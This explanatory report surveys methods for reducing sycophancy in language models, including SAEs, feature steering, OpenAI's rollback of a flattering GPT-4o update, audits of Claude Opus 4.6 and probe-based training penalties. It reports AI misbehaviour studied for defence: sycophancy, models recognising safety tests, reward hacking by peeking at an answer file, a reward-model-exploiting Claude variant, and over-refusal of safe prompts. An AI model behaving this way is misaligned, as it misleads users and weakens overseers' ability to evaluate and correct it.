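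An SAE may still work after a small update to the model. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma-2-9B harmed the chat version's predictions almost as little as SAEs trained on the chat version did, though the base SAEs did less well on a direct measure of reconstruction. The researchers suggest that chat training mostly changes the strength of existing features and adds some new ones with little effect on the next token. Reusing a base model's SAE is a particular concern when the target is sycophancy, since Sun, Jun and colleagues found that their conversation features affected sycophancy mainly after chat training.

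When the base SAE isn't good enough, a developer can continue training it instead of starting again. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) made the chat-model SAEs in *Gemma Scope 2* this way, using replies from the Gemma 3 models. But moving from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 required a completely new collection of SAEs.

LoRAs and weight edits depend on the weights they were made for. An old LoRA may still work on an updated model if the matrices have the same shape, but the developer has to test it. For ROME, the developer should estimate C again and recompute each key and value. The developer also has to repeat any causal trace.

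How often this happens depends on who controls the model. A developer running an open-weight model can keep the same version for years. An API customer may have to switch when the provider retires a model, and can carry over only the prompt, the tests and any training examples for fine-tuning the new one.

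## What developers have done with deployed models

Developers report correcting sycophancy in deployed models with prompts, rollbacks and further training. They report using steering vectors and SAE features mainly to examine models before release, and no company appears to have reported using them to make a public chatbot less sycophantic. These reports cover systems that people use, whereas most of the experiments used small open models. But the companies are describing their own products, usually without a comparison group. Because they don't have to disclose everything they do, they may also be using methods they haven't mentioned.

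### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

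OpenAI traces the problem to reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

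An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.9. If feedback has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the honest reply leads by

0.3(1 − w) − 0.5w = 0.3 − 0.8w

Training favours the honest reply when w is below 0.375 and the flattering one when it is above. OpenAI did not give the weights it used. It called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed.

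The update had passed OpenAI's usual checks. Its test scores generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update because users had responded well. Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest that a trial measuring what users like may favour a sycophantic model.

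In its first announcement about GPT-4o's sycophancy, quoted on its forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A copy of the announcement kept by Longterm Wiki lists plans to change training methods and system prompts and to give users more ways to test models. OpenAI then said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would block a launch over behaviour or personality problems, even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let some volunteers try certain models before release.

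Changing the system prompt was the fastest remedy, since OpenAI could do it within hours. OpenAI says the change reduced much of the harm but gives no measurements. It also began replacing the model the next day, so the episode doesn't show how well the new prompt would have worked alone. OpenAI doesn't mention steering or editing the model, and it had little need to try either because the previous version was still available.

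OpenAI has since reported progress with ordinary training. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, researchers added to the training data a small share of conversations that tested traits such as truthfulness and concern for people's well-being. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks covering sycophancy and other behaviours, though that total doesn't show how much sycophancy fell.

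### Golden Gate Claude

Anthropic's best-known public use of feature steering was a 24-hour demonstration in May 2024, when anyone could talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which Anthropic had turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes typical results. When asked how to spend $10, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. When Willison (2024, *Golden Gate Claude*) asked for pet pelican names, the model's first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

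The Golden Gate Bridge feature plainly changed what the model wrote, but it also made the model much less useful for anything unrelated to the bridge. Anthropic warned users not to expect "reasonable" responses, in a notice that appears in a chat saved by riceissa (2024), *golden gate claude, round 1*.

Anthropic contrasted the method with prompting and fine-tuning, calling it "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. The change was precise in targeting one feature, but it affected most conversations, as one would expect from turning a feature up instead of off. Anthropic wanted a visible effect, so the demonstration doesn't show how much less useful a milder setting would have made the model. Anthropic later described its early steering tests as qualitative in *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), which measured the side effects of steering for social bias.

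Goodfire also let the public steer a model, through the interface in its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. By February 2026 it had retired both the interface and its API. Goodfire gave no reason in its notice, so the withdrawal is weak evidence against feature steering. In a production use that Goodfire lists from October 2025, SAEs help the Japanese company Rakuten detect personal data in text.

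### Steering and reading models before release

Before releasing a model, a developer can steer a test copy to learn how it behaves and then release the model without the steering vector. Side effects matter less in this kind of audit than in a product, because users never talk to the steered copy.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used steering vectors when auditing Claude Opus 4.6. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would with real users, so the auditors tried to suppress this recognition. They made the vectors by comparing activations on a prompt that said the model was being tested with activations on a matched prompt. They then subtracted the vectors at every layer, at strengths of up to 10% of the typical size of a middle-layer activation,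 which generally left the text coherent.

In six of nine alignment tests, the model showed almost no sign of recognising that it was being tested, even without steering. In the other three, such signs became rarer as the steering got stronger, both in what the model wrote and in its activations. Auditors can use this kind of steering to check whether a model's good behaviour depends on it suspecting a test.

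To look for signs of suspicion in the activations, the researchers used a natural language autoencoder, which describes an activation in sentences instead of as a list of features. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a short description of it. A second, shortened copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation. Training rewards descriptions that lead to good estimates, scored by the fraction of variance explained:

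FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing this average scores 0, and a perfect guess scores 1. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries of text, which gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8. Some early runs without the summaries produced garbled descriptions even as the score rose, so a good score doesn't guarantee that a description is readable, let alone true.

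The descriptions still led to useful discoveries. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native speaker of that language long before it replied. The researchers then found faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not. In a case like this, a developer can correct the training data and may not need to steer the finished model.

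In another test, the auditors rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. SAE features supported this explanation, because features for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the problem and influenced its final answer more than the tool's result did. The auditors could check this hypothesis without clamping any features.

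Auditors need to check the descriptions because they often include false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about specific details, and that claims repeated across several tokens were more likely to be true. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 recognised a test in more than 5% of transcripts. In seven of those evaluations, its output never stated this. The same method flagged 4% of ordinary coding conversations, so small percentages are weak evidence that the model recognised a test.

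The researchers also compared natural language autoencoders with SAEs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit the errors of a reward model, a program that scores replies during training. For example, this version adds chocolate to recipes because the reward model supposedly scores them higher, whether or not the user wants it. The researchers call this "reward-model sycophancy". AI agents with access to the autoencoder could discover the cause of this behaviour without seeing the training data, while access to SAE features did not reliably help. However, the researchers had trained both tools only on general text, and the autoencoder may have had an advantage because it started as a copy of the altered model. Anthropic also developed the method, built the test and used its own models to run and grade the audits.

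### Internal signals during training

A developer can also use internal signals to train a model instead of changing its activations afterwards, so the resulting model needs no steering code. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, a 2024 workshop paper by Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman, was an early attempt to do this for sycophancy. The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) at Berkeley presented the method as a general way to reduce behaviours that training on human feedback does not sufficiently discourage.

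The most detailed results so far come from Goodfire, whose *Features as Rewards* used probes as reward signals to reduce hallucinations. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried similar rewards against sycophancy, but these worked no better than lowering the learning rate, which also reduced what the model learned. Penalising the model's reliance on a sycophancy direction worked much better.

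Researchers found that preference training, which uses pairs of chosen and rejected replies, made OLMo 3 much more likely to give way when a user objected to an answer. Yet a language model classified fewer than 1% of the replies as sycophantic, and more of those were rejected replies than chosen ones. Most of the chosen replies came from a large Qwen model and the rejected ones from a small Qwen model, which is less than a tenth as sycophantic. The researchers suspect that OLMo 3 learned the general difference between the two Qwen models. Removing 30,000 suspicious pairs barely reduced the sycophancy, as one would expect if the signal was spread across the data.

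The penalty is computed from the preference margin s, which measures how strongly the model favours the chosen reply. Suppose s = 2q + 3y, where q is a quality component of the activation and y is a sycophancy component. The gradient of s with respect to y is 3, so when y is 0.5, gradient × input is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. Training adds a penalty proportional to the square of this, 2.25. The model can avoid the penalty by reducing the coefficient of y from 3 to 0, so that sycophancy no longer affects its preference. It doesn't have to remove y from the activation, so a probe can still detect it there.

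On the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, this penalty kept sycophancy near its level before preference training and preserved nearly all of the usual gains on six benchmarks. It also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Adding a sycophancy vector during training, as in *Persona Vectors*, gave moderate results. Copying the weights of five layers from the penalised model into the ordinary one also reduced sycophancy, apparently by about three-quarters as much as the full method. It may therefore be possible to turn the result into a more limited weight edit.

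In the test, a user tells the model "That's incorrect. Acknowledge the mistake." and the researchers count how often the model changes its answer. As they describe it, the count doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, so a model that became stubborn, like Ma and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama, would also score well. The penalty prevents sycophancy from increasing but doesn't remove sycophancy the model already had. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that this existing sycophancy accounts for most of OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions.

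Rewards based on internal signals worked better against cheating. Fel and colleagues gave a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model arithmetic puzzles and an answer file it was not supposed to open. Ordinary training raised the rate of peeking from about 15% to 100%. When they subtracted a probe's score from the reward, peeking almost disappeared and the model solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles honestly. In a separate experiment on harmful requests, a reward based only on internal signals cut harmfulness scores from about 0.7 to 0.01, but the models refused 14% to 20% of safe prompts.

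Training against a probe can also make the probe less reliable. In the cheating experiment, the original probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 57% when training could directly adjust the activations it read, though a newly trained probe recovered the signal. The sycophancy penalty had a smaller effect, lowering the original direction's score for detecting sycophancy from 0.981 to 0.931, where 0.5 is chance. A new probe detected sycophancy perfectly. *Do Persona Vectors Track Sycophancy Under RL Fine-Tuning?*, a small student project by Carneiro, found that a language-model judge and a trait vector gave conflicting ratings to the same replies, and that combining them in the reward did not resolve the conflict.

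Goodfire tested open models, not a chatbot in public use. Booth writes in the *TIME* report *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that the models were roughly 1/300th the size of frontier systems. Fel expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which would make the method easier to apply, but Goodfire has not yet tested this at that scale. The company also rents interpretability tools to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Naomi Saphra, a Boston University researcher whom Booth interviewed, thinks the work could be a breakthrough, but says its practical use will depend partly on whether the improvement justifies the human effort of finding and interpreting the internal patterns. According to Booth, Anthropic already uses probes for a more limited purpose, which is to flag possible problems before an answer reaches the user.
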